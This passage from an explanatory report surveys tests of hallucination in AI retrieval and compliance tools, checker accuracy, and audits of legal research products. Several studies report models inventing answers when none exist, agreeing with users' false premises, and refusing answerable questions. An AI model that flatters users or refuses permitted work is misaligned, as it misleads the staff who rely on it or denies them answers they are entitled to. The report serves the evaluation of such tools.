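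The accuracy figure depends on the quality of the answer key. For a question about Unilever's business segments in 2021, the key listed five areas of strategic growth, and only two of the twenty models matched it. The passages also contained the company's three formal reporting segments, which an accountant might well prefer. During quality checks, Spörer had corrected 82 human-written reference answers, 67 of them because they were incomplete.

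### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes a search fails because the documents don't contain the answer. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, tested this with a benchmark called RIKER. A program fills a database with invented landlords, tenants and employees, then uses it to write leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Because the database holds every fact in the documents, the program can also score answers without a human or AI judge. Some questions ask about people who aren't in the documents, or about the pet deposit in a lease with no clause on pets, so any specific answer must be made up.

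Roig, who works for the AI vendor Kamiwaza, put the whole collection into the prompt, so the search could not fail. In his most thorough test, ten models each faced four sets of 150 questions with answers and 150 without, eight times over. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Right when the answer existed | Made up an answer when none existed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 96.7% | 2.1% |
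| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.1% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.3% | 38.8% |
| Granite-4-Small | 67.5% | 54.5% |

A firm that tested the first two models only on answerable questions would find them almost equal and miss that DeepSeek-V3.1 made up answers eight times as often as the other.

Some models can now take in hundreds of documents at once, but Roig's results suggest that it is risky for a firm with a weak search to skip the search and give the model everything. GLM-4.6 made up answers to 10% of the unanswerable questions when the collection was 32,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), 23% at 128,000 tokens, and 79% at 200,000. The 10% figure is rough because the smallest collection came with only about 11 unanswerable questions.

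Performance also fell on questions that require combining many documents. Qwen3-Next-80B, the best model on the longest collection, stayed between 89% and 94% on questions about a single document as the collection grew. On questions that involved counting or comparing across documents, it fell from 93% to 81% and then to 60%. An officer who asks which complaint files are due for destruction this quarter is asking a question that spans documents.

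These open models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle long collections better. But Roig's documents were unusually easy to work with. They had no scanning errors and never contradicted each other, so no model could mistakenly answer from an outdated policy.

### Tests that companies ran on their own material

PwC Germany has built a chatbot that answers its staff's questions about risk and quality rules, such as which tax services an auditor may sell to a client. In *Advancing Risk and Quality Assurance*, Hillebrand, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested it on 124 questions with reference answers that thirteen of the firm's experts had helped write. GPT-4o compared the chatbot's answers with the reference answers and scored them from 0 to 5. Its scores correlated at 0.70 with the experts' own scores. The next section covers how far to trust this kind of scoring.

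The researchers compared fourteen retrieval settings. They varied the length and overlap of the passages, the number retrieved (5, 10 or 20) and the model that turned text into vectors. They also compared keyword, vector and hybrid search, and tried giving the firm's internal documents double weight. The best setting, a hybrid search with the extra weight, scored 3.79 and the worst scored 3.56. Without the extra weight, the best setting scored 3.76. Scores typically varied by 0.03 or 0.04 between runs, so the extra weight may have made no difference.

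Vector search alone, the usual approach, scored 3.72, compared with 3.79 for the best retrieval setting with GPT-4o. That small difference is hard to reconcile with the "substantial improvements over traditional RAG approaches" that Hillebrand and colleagues describe. The choice of language model mattered more. Replacing GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo in the best retrieval setting lowered the score to 3.27.

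An average of 3.79 out of 5 could mean that every answer was fairly good, or that about 76% were perfect and the rest worthless, so it does not show that 76% of answers were correct. A compliance department would regard those two chatbots very differently. The researchers also told GPT-4o to penalise missing details only slightly, so an answer of "six years" that left out the lawsuit exception might have lost few points.

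Yang and colleagues tested RegGuard, the compliance assistant at the drug company Roche, on 967 questions and answers that GPT-4 had written from 139 of the company's documents. Two compliance officers checked 15% of the questions and answers. They rated the answers 3.87 out of 5, but the questions' relevance to real compliance work 2.89.

The main measure was the share of statements in RegGuard's answers that the retrieved passages supported. With ordinary chunking, no reranker and 15 passages per question, 14.8% of statements had no support. RegGuard's own chunking and reranker cut this to 7.5%. With three passages, they cut it only from 11.0% to 8.9%. Retrieving more passages therefore increased the share of unsupported statements with the ordinary setup but reduced it with RegGuard's, presumably because RegGuard's brought in less irrelevant text.

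A supported statement can still come from the wrong document. At its best, RegGuard retrieved the document the question was based on 80% of the time. In the other cases, it may have found the same rule in another document or given a well-supported answer from a rule that didn't apply.

There are two reasons for caution about these results. With ordinary chunking, the share of questions for which RegGuard found the right document fell from 69% to 60% as the number of passages rose from 3 to 15. This shouldn't happen, because the top 15 passages ought to include the top 3, and Yang and colleagues don't explain it. They also drew two independent samples of the documents, 20% for training the reranker and 25% for testing it. Unless they removed the overlap, about a fifth of the test documents would also have been in the training sample.

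Another Roche tool, DiscoVerse, searches four decades of records on discontinued drugs. In *DiscoVerse*, Zheng, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) asked it seven questions about each of 180 molecules, including what dose humans were first given. Roche scientists checked the answers against the original documents. Depending on the question, 71% to 91% of the answers it gave were right.

The researchers also report near-perfect recall, with 100% on six of the seven questions. Recall normally measures how much of the available information a search finds, but here it fell only when the tool refused to answer even though the information was in the files. A wrong dose counted as a false positive, even if the right dose was in the files. The tool therefore gave no false refusals on those six questions, but it may still have given wrong answers.

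The answers about effective doses were the least reliable. The published scores imply that the tool correctly reported finding nothing for about 60% of the molecules and gave an answer for the other 40%. It gave a wrong answer for 11% of all molecules, or 29% of those for which it gave an answer.

In one case, the tool reported a dose given to monkeys as the first human dose. In another, it described a planned dose as one that people had already received. These statements were false but looked sound, so they are hallucinations in the sense used here. Zheng and colleagues write that the errors were "not hallucinations but failures of contextual understanding", although their list of examples labels one "hallucinated adverse event". They did not score the two hardest questions, one of which was why Roche had dropped each drug. The project leaders who knew had left, and some of the records were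 missing.

### Telling the tool to abstain

The easiest way to reduce guessing is to instruct the model to decline when the evidence is insufficient. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested this on three older OpenAI models with 50 questions. Ten could be answered from the supplied text. In the other forty, the text was missing or irrelevant, two sources disagreed, or the user demanded an answer to an unanswerable question.

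Without the instruction, the models wrongly answered between 30% and 50% of all 50 questions. With it, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini made no such errors, and GPT-3.5 Turbo made three. The instruction also led GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to each decline one of the ten questions they could have answered, a false refusal rate of 10%.

For GPT-4o, the instruction prevented 15 wrong answers and lost one right one. This result was so favorable partly because four-fifths of the test questions had no answer, and a workplace tool with a decent search will face far fewer of those. If staff ask 1,000 questions and the search finds the answer to 900, the instruction would, at the same rates, prevent about 38 wrong answers and lose 90 right ones. That is still worthwhile if a wrong answer does as much harm as nine right answers do good, but not if the two count equally.

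The estimate of 90 is very uncertain because it is based on one refusal out of ten. The 95% confidence interval for the false refusal rate runs from below 1% to about 45%, so the loss could be from a handful of right answers to 400. A firm would need to try the instruction on a few hundred questions that its own documents can answer.

Hintsanen also tested a separate gate, a program that blocks answers with weak support. It calculates

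S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

and blocks the answer if S is above 0.55. Here A is the share of three attempts that agree, P is how closely the answer matches the one the model gives when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The gate caused no false refusals, but when two sources disagreed, it let through 70% of the answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

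For example, if the search for the compliance officer's question returns both versions of the records policy, the model may answer "four years" every time. With A = 1, P = 0.9 and C = 0.8, S is only 0.1, and the answer passes even if it is wrong, because the gate measures only how consistent the model is.

Hintsanen argues for combining the gate with the instruction. On the 50 questions, the combination did no better than the instruction alone for the two stronger models, and it avoided one more wrong answer for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also took about 22 model calls per question. A second test, which used 100 questions with no supporting text, gives stronger evidence for the gate. The instruction got GPT-3.5 Turbo to decline only 62 of them, while the gate blocked all 100. A firm that runs a small, cheap model may need a similar gate.

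Another option is to train a small separate model to decide which answers to release. Joren and colleagues based this decision on the main model's confidence and on whether the context was sufficient. The share of released answers that were correct rose by 2–10%. The method works with closed commercial models, and the firm can choose how many questions to decline. Training the main model itself worked less well. After training, Mistral 3 declined more often but also gave fewer correct answers.

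Some refusals are unrelated to the evidence. In Spörer's tests, three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused the same five financial questions about the distiller Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, refused 20 questions, including six about Nintendo, when Spörer used its developer's own service, but answered all 20 when he sent them through an intermediary. A firm should therefore test for refusals on the exact service it plans to use.

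### Returning only approved answers

A stricter design prevents the model from writing answers. Experts prepare a list of questions and answers in advance, and the tool finds the entry closest to what the employee asked. A language model then decides whether that entry matches the question. If it does, the tool returns the approved answer word for word; otherwise, it declines. *RAL2M* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this removes invented text but introduces a new kind of error, since the tool can return an approved answer to a different question.

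If the brokerage's list has an entry on emails but none on complaint files, the officer who asks about complaint files may receive the answer for emails, "three years". The compliance department approved that answer, but it is wrong for her question. If the tool also displays the question the answer was approved for, she has a good chance of noticing.

The researchers built a list of 10,020 questions and answers from public collections, and used a language model to write 82,606 test queries. Half of the queries meant the same as a question on the list. The other half were near misses, on the same topic but asking for something else. The right-hand column below is calculated from the published scores:

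| Method | Wrong matches accepted | Right matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 61% | about 78% |
| Majority vote of five small models | 49% | about 73% |
| Debate between models | 1% | about 7% |
| Hong and colleagues' method | 14% | about 56% |

GPT-5 accepted most candidates, right or wrong. Debate rejected nearly every candidate, which almost eliminated wrong matches. A simple vote helped little because several models tended to make the same mistakes. Hong and colleagues' method learns from labelled examples which of the five models to trust on each kind of query, and how much their judgements depend on each other. It did best overall, but it still rejected more than four in ten of the right matches, and about a quarter of the answers it returned belonged to a different question.

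Half of the queries were near misses by design, so a real tool would probably do better than these results. The method needs a lot of labelled data. With about 5,800 training queries, it accepted 48% of wrong matches, little better than the vote. Someone also has to keep the approved answers up to date, or the tool will return outdated ones, such as an old retention period.

### From a test to daily use

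Controlled tests work well for comparing versions of a tool, because the tester can change one thing and keep the rest the same. Spörer gave twenty models identical passages, so differences in their scores must come from the models or the scoring. Such comparisons can also be stable across test collections. When Roig generated three new collections of the same kind, the scores of the two best models moved by only 1.5 percentage points, and the four models he retested kept the same ranking.

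The error rates are much harder to apply to daily use, partly because test writers remove the vagueness of real questions. Jackson and colleagues revised or discarded ambiguous questions, and Spörer added the company's name and the year to every question. The officer at the brokerage might not mention the lawsuit because she doesn't know that it matters. A test question that asks how long to keep a complaint file "if the customer has sued" already identifies the relevant fact, which is the hardest part of answering.

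The tests also provide little evidence on how the tools handle outdated documents. Hintsanen's ten questions with conflicting sources come closest, but they don't cover a search that returns only the old version. A firm could test this with little effort by deleting the current versions of fifty policies from a copy of its document collection, leaving only the old ones, and counting how often the tool presents an old rule as current.

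Of the retrieval tool tests described here, only Spörer's measured how well people do the same task. Without that figure, a firm can't tell whether a tool that gets 10% of answers wrong is worse than the colleague staff used to ask.

A small test cannot establish a very low error rate. If a tool made no serious errors on 124 questions, the number in the PwC test, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 2.4% at the usual 95% confidence level. At 1,000 questions a month, that would be about 24 serious errors. To show that the rate is below 1%, a firm would need about 300 questions without a serious error, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000. The questions would have to be a random sample of those its staff ask, which the firm can collect only once staff are using the tool.

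## Tests of automatic hallucination checkers

Few firms can have experts read thousands of answers, so firms and researchers often use an automatic checker, a second model or program that evaluates the first one's answers. Some companies also use a checker to block bad answers before staff see them. Any errors it misses still reach staff, and when a study relies on a checker, the checker's mistakes affect the published error rate. PwC's researchers took that risk when they used automatic scores for their chatbot, which correlated at only 0.70 with the experts' scores.

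### How a checker works

Suppose the brokerage tool's answer to the compliance officer is to keep a complaint file for six years, and at least until any lawsuit ends. A typical checker first splits this answer into claims, here the six-year period and the lawsuit exception. It then looks for the source passage most relevant to each claim and checks whether the passage supports it. Some checkers also distinguish claims that the passage contradicts from claims that it doesn't mention. If a claim fails the check, the system blocks the answer, corrects the claim or shows the answer with a warning.

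If the search found the six-year rule but missed the appendix, the checker will mark the exception for lawsuits as unsupported, even though it is true. Deleting the exception would leave the officer with only the six-year rule.

Cloud providers sell checkers as ready-made filters. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes one that scores each answer on how well the source supports it and how relevant it is to the question. If either score is below a threshold the firm sets, such as 0.7, the filter blocks the answer or only records the problem. The default version lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences, so it may penalise an answer that correctly combines two rules.

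Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a similar service that can also rewrite unsupported text to match the source. In one example, a user asks for the current interest rate, and the service changes "5%" to "4.5%" because the source gives 4.5% as of July 2024. If the rate has since risen to 5%, the service has replaced a right answer with a wrong one. It could also change a correct "six years" to "four years" if the search returned only the 2021 policy.

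Three figures describe how well a checker works. The catch rate, which researchers call recall, is the share of wrong answers that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Many studies combine precision and recall into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect checker scores 1, and a low value of either figure pulls the score down.

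All of these figures depend on what the checker's instructions count as an error. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic labels with a person's labels on 900 answers to general questions. The person had marked answers that contained something false. The researchers told each model first to flag anything that a short reference answer didn't support, and then to flag only what was false. These rates are calculated from their published counts:

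| Checker | Told to flag | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Unsupported claims | 99% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | False claims | 88% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Unsupported claims | 89% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | False claims | 86% | 11% |

GPT-5.4 flagged many true details because the reference answers were too short to include them. A workplace checker can compare answers with whole passages, and a firm may well want it to flag unsupported claims. But two studies could use the same model to check the same answers and publish very different hallucination rates because they gave it different instructions.

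### A test on Korean financial dialogues

In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the Korean university KAIST and the bank KakaoBank tested twelve general models as checkers. Their benchmark contains 808 dialogues based on documents from Korea's financial regulator and its consumer agency. GPT-4o wrote the original conversations. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then planted errors, so that half of the 808 dialogues contain one, and people reviewed the results. A planted error might be a changed figure, one type of loan swapped for another, or a false refusal.

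| Model | Precision | Catch rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 84% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 78% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91% | 61% | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 96% | 0.67 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best F1 score. The twelve models caught between 53% and 96% of the errors. Llama 3.1 8B caught the most, but that means little because it flagged nearly every answer, including about 88% of the correct ones. Since half of the dialogues contained errors, a program that flagged every answer would still get an F1 score of 0.67.

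In a second test, the models had to tell justified refusals from false ones. GPT-5 recognised 90% of the false refusals but only 35% of the justified ones, so it often treated a correct "I could not find this" as a fault. Three other models recognised 94% of the justified refusals and none of the false ones, which suggests that they approved refusals without checking whether the answer was there. Cho and colleagues call refusals the weakest area for every model, although four of the twelve did worse on either correct answers or hallucinations. If a firm used GPT-5 to choose between two versions of its tool, the model might mark down the more cautious one, which would reward guessing, as the accuracy tests in the second section do.

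Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that a trained detector scored an F1 of 0.996 on a collection of planted errors, but only 0.66 to 0.69 on collections of natural ones. In K-FinHallu, detection also depended on which model had planted the error. GPT-5 caught 82% of the irrelevant answers that GPT-4o wrote, but 41% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tended to pick a neighbouring fact from the same document.

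Cho and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,624 similar dialogues. It classified 90% of the test cases correctly, compared with 86% for GPT-5, the best general model. But it had learned from errors planted in the same way as those in the test, so its lead might not carry over to natural errors.

To see which errors models make on their own, the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answer the 404 questions from the error-free dialogues. GPT-5-mini compared the answers with the originals, and a keyword search picked out the refusals.

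| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals | 186 | 3 |
| False acceptances | 14 | 44 |
| Other wrong, unsupported or irrelevant answers | 14 | 21 |
| Total | 214 (53%) | 68 (17%) |

Cho and colleagues count false refusals as hallucinations, which makes GPT-4o's hallucination rate three times that of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without false refusals, the rates are 7% for GPT-4o and 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have superseded both, so these rates are out of date. The same types of error also appeared in a field test of 2,265 answers from a Korean financial service.

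### An audit of a cardiology checker

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) checked, one by one, their checker's verdicts on every claim it flagged on its first pass. Most studies don't check verdicts this way. They wrote 160 questions on four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), and 100 of the questions were about patients from published case reports.

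GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory, which gave it many chances to make natural errors. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, served as the checker. It split the answer into claims and compared each general claim with five guideline passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any claim the checker had refuted, and the checker examined the new answer, for up to three rounds. The researchers ran this process three times with each of four search methods, producing 1,920 final answers.

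The checker flagged 606 claims on the first pass:

| Finding of the audit | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | 284 | 47% |
| Mistake by the checker | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| Based on a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

A study that relied on the checker would have reported 606 hallucinations, more than twice the true number. However, the audit may slightly overstate the checker's errors. A practising internist confirmed the true hallucinations, but the paper describes no similar review of the checker's supposed mistakes. GPT-5.4, used as a second checker on the same claims, also refuted 113 of those 235 claims.

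The 284 true hallucinations included only 59 distinct ones, because many flags concerned the same claim in different runs. Of these 59, 25 gave a wrong number, such as a threshold or a dose. Another 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Eight gave the wrong formal grade, and six applied a rule to the wrong group of patients. Only six were outright inventions, which attributed content to a part of the guideline that didn't contain it. A slightly wrong threshold is much harder for a doctor to spot than an invented treatment.

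#### The four search methods

The checker can only compare a claim with the passages it is given, so Masimov and colleagues varied how it searched the guidelines:

| Search method | Flags | True hallucinations | Precision | Distinct hallucinations found, of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages, with tables kept whole | 141 | 63 | 45% | 42 |
| Small passages, with many tables split up | 154 | 72 | 47% | 42 |
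| Small passages from the right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45% | 43 |
| Small passages from the right section | 154 | 78 | 51% | 47 |

Limiting the search to the right section worked best, but each method produced only about 150 flags, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The researchers also knew which section each question came from, whereas a workplace tool would have to identify it. Combining the methods had a clearer benefit. When all four flagged a claim, it was a true hallucination 56% of the time, compared with 26% when only one did.

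A single run of the system found only 36% to 41% of the 59 hallucinations, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. Masimov and colleagues therefore recommend running it three times. However, each run seems to have started with a newly written answer, so some of the extra errors may not have been in the earlier answers. Checking the same answer three times might find far fewer extra errors.

#### What the checker missed

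To estimate how many errors the checker missed, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing its verdicts. Five were wrong, including one that gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The sample deliberately overrepresented claims that the second checker had disputed. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval: 0.7% to 6.7%).

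The checker probably missed about 450 errors among the 14,274 claims it accepted, and it caught 284. This implies that it caught about 39% of all errors, although the interval runs from 23% to 75%.

The missed errors also change the study's main result. Masimov and colleagues report that only 1.7% of final answers contained genuine errors and that the system cut hallucinated content roughly tenfold. These figures count only errors that the checker was still flagging at the end. If the errors it accepted stayed in the answers, the total fell by about a third, from about 740 to about 500, and roughly one missed error remained for every four answers.

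Rewriting also introduced new errors, including 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final answers. The checker wrongly marked 75 distinct claims as refuted when they agreed with the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote 15 of them into false claims.

The second checker could still help a hospital decide what its experts should review. About 2% of the claims that both checkers accepted were wrong, compared with three of the eleven on which the second checker disagreed. The difference is large, although eleven claims are too few to give a reliable rate.

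### Deleting or rewriting unsupported claims

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared several repair methods in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers, summaries and other texts in which people had marked the unsupported passages. They took 916 texts that a trained detector had flagged and split them into 7,926 claims, 3,014 of which a second checker sent for repair.

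The simplest repair deleted the unsupported claim. Another replaced it with the closest text from the source, and a third had a model rewrite it. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, the system could delete the claim instead. In one case, a woman could face 15 years in prison, according to the source, and the summary added an arrest date that the source didn't give. Deletion removed the whole claim, while rewriting removed only the date and kept the possible prison term.

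Three models then judged which texts still contained hallucinations. The last three columns show how far the share of such texts fell, in percentage points:

| Repair | Text kept | Judged by Qwen 2.5 | Judged by Llama 3.1 | Judged by Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 64% | 39 | 26 | 4 |
| Rewriting | 80% | 28 | 21 | 1.5 |

Deletion was more effective than rewriting according to all three judges' labels, but the measured benefit varied between judges by a factor of nine for deletion and eighteen for rewriting. Gemma 2 labelled nearly every text as hallucinated both before and after repair, so its results could show little improvement. Human annotators had found no errors in 176 of the 916 texts. Before any repair, Qwen 2.5 labelled 26% of these 176 as error-free, compared with 22% for Llama 3.1 and 2% for Gemma 2.

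Deletion also has an advantage on this measure, because a shorter text contains fewer claims that could be wrong, and an empty text contains none. The researchers didn't measure whether the repaired texts were still useful. One replacement swapped a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere for a sentence about its menu, and the researchers counted this as keeping the text.

The system edited 83.5% of the texts in which people had found no errors. The claim checker caught 86% of the unsupported claims that the researchers could match to human labels, but only 40% of its flags were correct. A firm that used a checker like this to repair answers automatically would also remove a lot of sound advice.

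### How a checker distorts an error rate

Let r be the true share of wrong answers, c the checker's catch rate and f its false-alarm rate. The share of answers that it flags is then

measured error rate = r × c + (1 − r) × f

This is a version of a formula in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 (5%) are wrong, and the firm can choose between two invented checkers:

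| | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1% |
| Wrong answers flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Right answers flagged | 95 | 9.5 |
| Measured error rate | 13.5% | about 3% |

The strict checker performs about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in K-FinHallu, but its estimated error rate is nearly three times the true rate of 5% because there are 19 right answers for every wrong one. The lenient checker's estimate is closer to 5% but too low, which makes the tool look safer than it is.

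The strict checker may still be the better filter. If the firm blocks every answer this checker flags, 10 of the remaining 865 answers are wrong, or 1.2%, compared with about 3.1% for the lenient checker. However, the firm would block 95 right answers along with 40 wrong ones.

Number formatting can cause false alarms. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) describes a checker for financial figures that had a false-alarm rate of 13%. Six of its seven false alarms were on output from one model, which had copied figures correctly but written them in forms the checker didn't handle, such as "$X million".

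Some newer models raise few false alarms. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested checkers on 1,161 reviews of scientific papers, of which 20 contained hallucinations. A specially trained model found all 20 but flagged 272 reviews in total. Claude Opus 4.7 found 17 and wrongly flagged about three reviews, a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. Its catch rate is uncertain because there were so few true cases, but its flags would take far less time to check than the specially trained model's.

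A firm that knows its checker's error rates can correct the measured rate, m:

r = (m − f) / (c − f)

For the strict checker, this gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, the true rate. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f. The firm would calculate an error rate of 7.6% if it believed f was 8%, and 2.2% if it believed f was 12%.

To measure the checker's false-alarm rate to within two percentage points, people would have to identify about 860 correct answers and count how many the checker flags. If they instead reviewed 860 randomly chosen answers, they could measure the tool's error rate to within about 1.5 points without a checker. The corrected checker's estimate would be uncertain by at least 2.7 points. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected checker can beat human review alone under some conditions, but in this example it doesn't.

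The correction also fails if the system never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, a failure rate of zero, while human reviewers found 23 defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI judge had written notes about suspected faults in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed tests.

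Checker errors don't necessarily cancel out when a firm compares two versions of a tool. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which the share of good answers rises from 63% to 65%. The checker passes 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because the style has changed, and it passes 5% of the bad answers from both. The measured score falls by a quarter of a percentage point, so the firm would reject a real improvement. Testing more questions wouldn't fix this. People would have to label a sample of answers from each version to find out whether the checker treats both versions alike.

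## Audits of commercial products

Most firms buy their question-answering tools, and vendors rarely let customers change the search method or see exactly what text the model received. In an audit, outsiders ask the finished product questions as a customer would and grade its answers. The best-known audit covers legal research tools that their vendors had advertised as avoiding hallucinations.

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

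In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three legal research products in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and AI-Assisted Research from Westlaw search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI searches only practical guides written by lawyers at Thomson Reuters, which also owns Westlaw. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, also asked OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions without giving it documents to search. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so the comparison gives a rough idea of what a legal database adds.

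The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't drop the ones the tools answered well. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice papers. Another 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, 22 contained a false assumption, and 30 were about simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion. They pasted each question into the products by hand and graded the answers themselves.

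Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and true answers without citations as incomplete. Four of the seven errors the compliance officer at the brokerage could encounter would be hallucinations under this definition: the answers of seven, four and three years, and "six years" with a link to the email policy. The answer that leaves out lawsuits would count as accurate if it cited the right policy, because they accepted partial answers. Their hallucination rates therefore exclude some dangerous omissions.

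| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's overall hallucination rate only because it answered so few questions. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three products, but direct answers from the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's.

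The comparison may also be biased towards the legal products. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary" so that, like the legal tools, it would make definite claims they could check. This instruction pushes a model towards guessing, and a more cautious one might have produced fewer false answers and more refusals.

With 202 questions, chance alone could move each overall rate by five or six percentage points. Grading adds some uncertainty, because a fourth evaluator who labelled 48 of the answers using only the written rules matched the original labels 85% of the time. Neither problem is large enough to explain the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw.

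Westlaw hallucinated more often partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If every word in a Lexis+ AI answer carried the same risk of error, the tool would have hallucinated on about 26% of questions at Westlaw's length, which would close a little over half of the gap. Even so, a longer answer takes a lawyer more time to check and is more likely to contain an error.

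### Why the legal tools went wrong

The products listed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare these with the answers and infer what had gone wrong. Many hallucinations had more than one cause:

| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
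| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's main weakness was its search. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term that sounds similar. For a question about deadlines in bankruptcy court, it retrieved a case about deadlines in tax court.

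Westlaw's tool more often found relevant material but misread it, a problem that better search would not fix. It reported that the Supreme Court had held in *Robers v. United States* that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the lost money, when the court had held the opposite. In a case about the online game *Second Life*, the tool attributed to the court a policy that the company being sued had announced and the judge had only described.

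The tools also had trouble with law that was no longer in force. Lexis+ AI presented one California rule as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Westlaw's database puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law on some point. Its tool never cited a flagged case in the answers the researchers graded, but it did repeat claims from overruled cases without citing them. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its text first and added citations afterwards, leaving out the flagged ones. If so, lawyers were shown the false claims without the flagged citations that would have warned them.

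The tools handled questions containing false assumptions better than expected. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected the assumptions, while Ask Practical Law AI usually declined to answer. The grading of these questions was lenient, since a refusal counted as correct if the tool reported finding no relevant sources.

### The vendors' claims and replies

Before the study, LexisNexis had promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive had said the company avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. Neither company had published evidence for its claim.

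The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool. Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to it. The company then objected that the researchers had used Practical Law for a purpose it wasn't designed for, according to LawNext, a legal technology news site. A law firm's knowledge officer, Greg Lambert, supported the objection with an example. Ask Practical Law AI had accepted the false claim that Justice Ginsburg dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, but Westlaw's tool corrected it when he asked the same question. (The example came from a trial run and didn't count towards the published rates.)

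Thomson Reuters' objection to the study's method was fair, but the fairer test produced a worse result for the company. After it gave the researchers access, its Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as either of the others, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024).

Thomson Reuters replied that the tool was about 90% accurate in its own tests, which used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. The company suggested that the Stanford set included types of question its customers rarely or never ask. That could explain some of the difference between the two results, but probably not most of it, because hallucination rates were also high on general research questions. Accuracy was also highest on the false-assumption questions, which are perhaps the least natural.

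The Stanford study and Thomson Reuters may also have used different definitions of accuracy. The study counts an answer that gets the law right but cites the wrong case as a hallucination, but a company's graders might well pass it. Dahn (2024), who heads product management at Westlaw, argues in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* for the word "errors" because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrications. Thomson Reuters's reply doesn't include the questions or the grading rules, so outsiders can't check the 90% figure.

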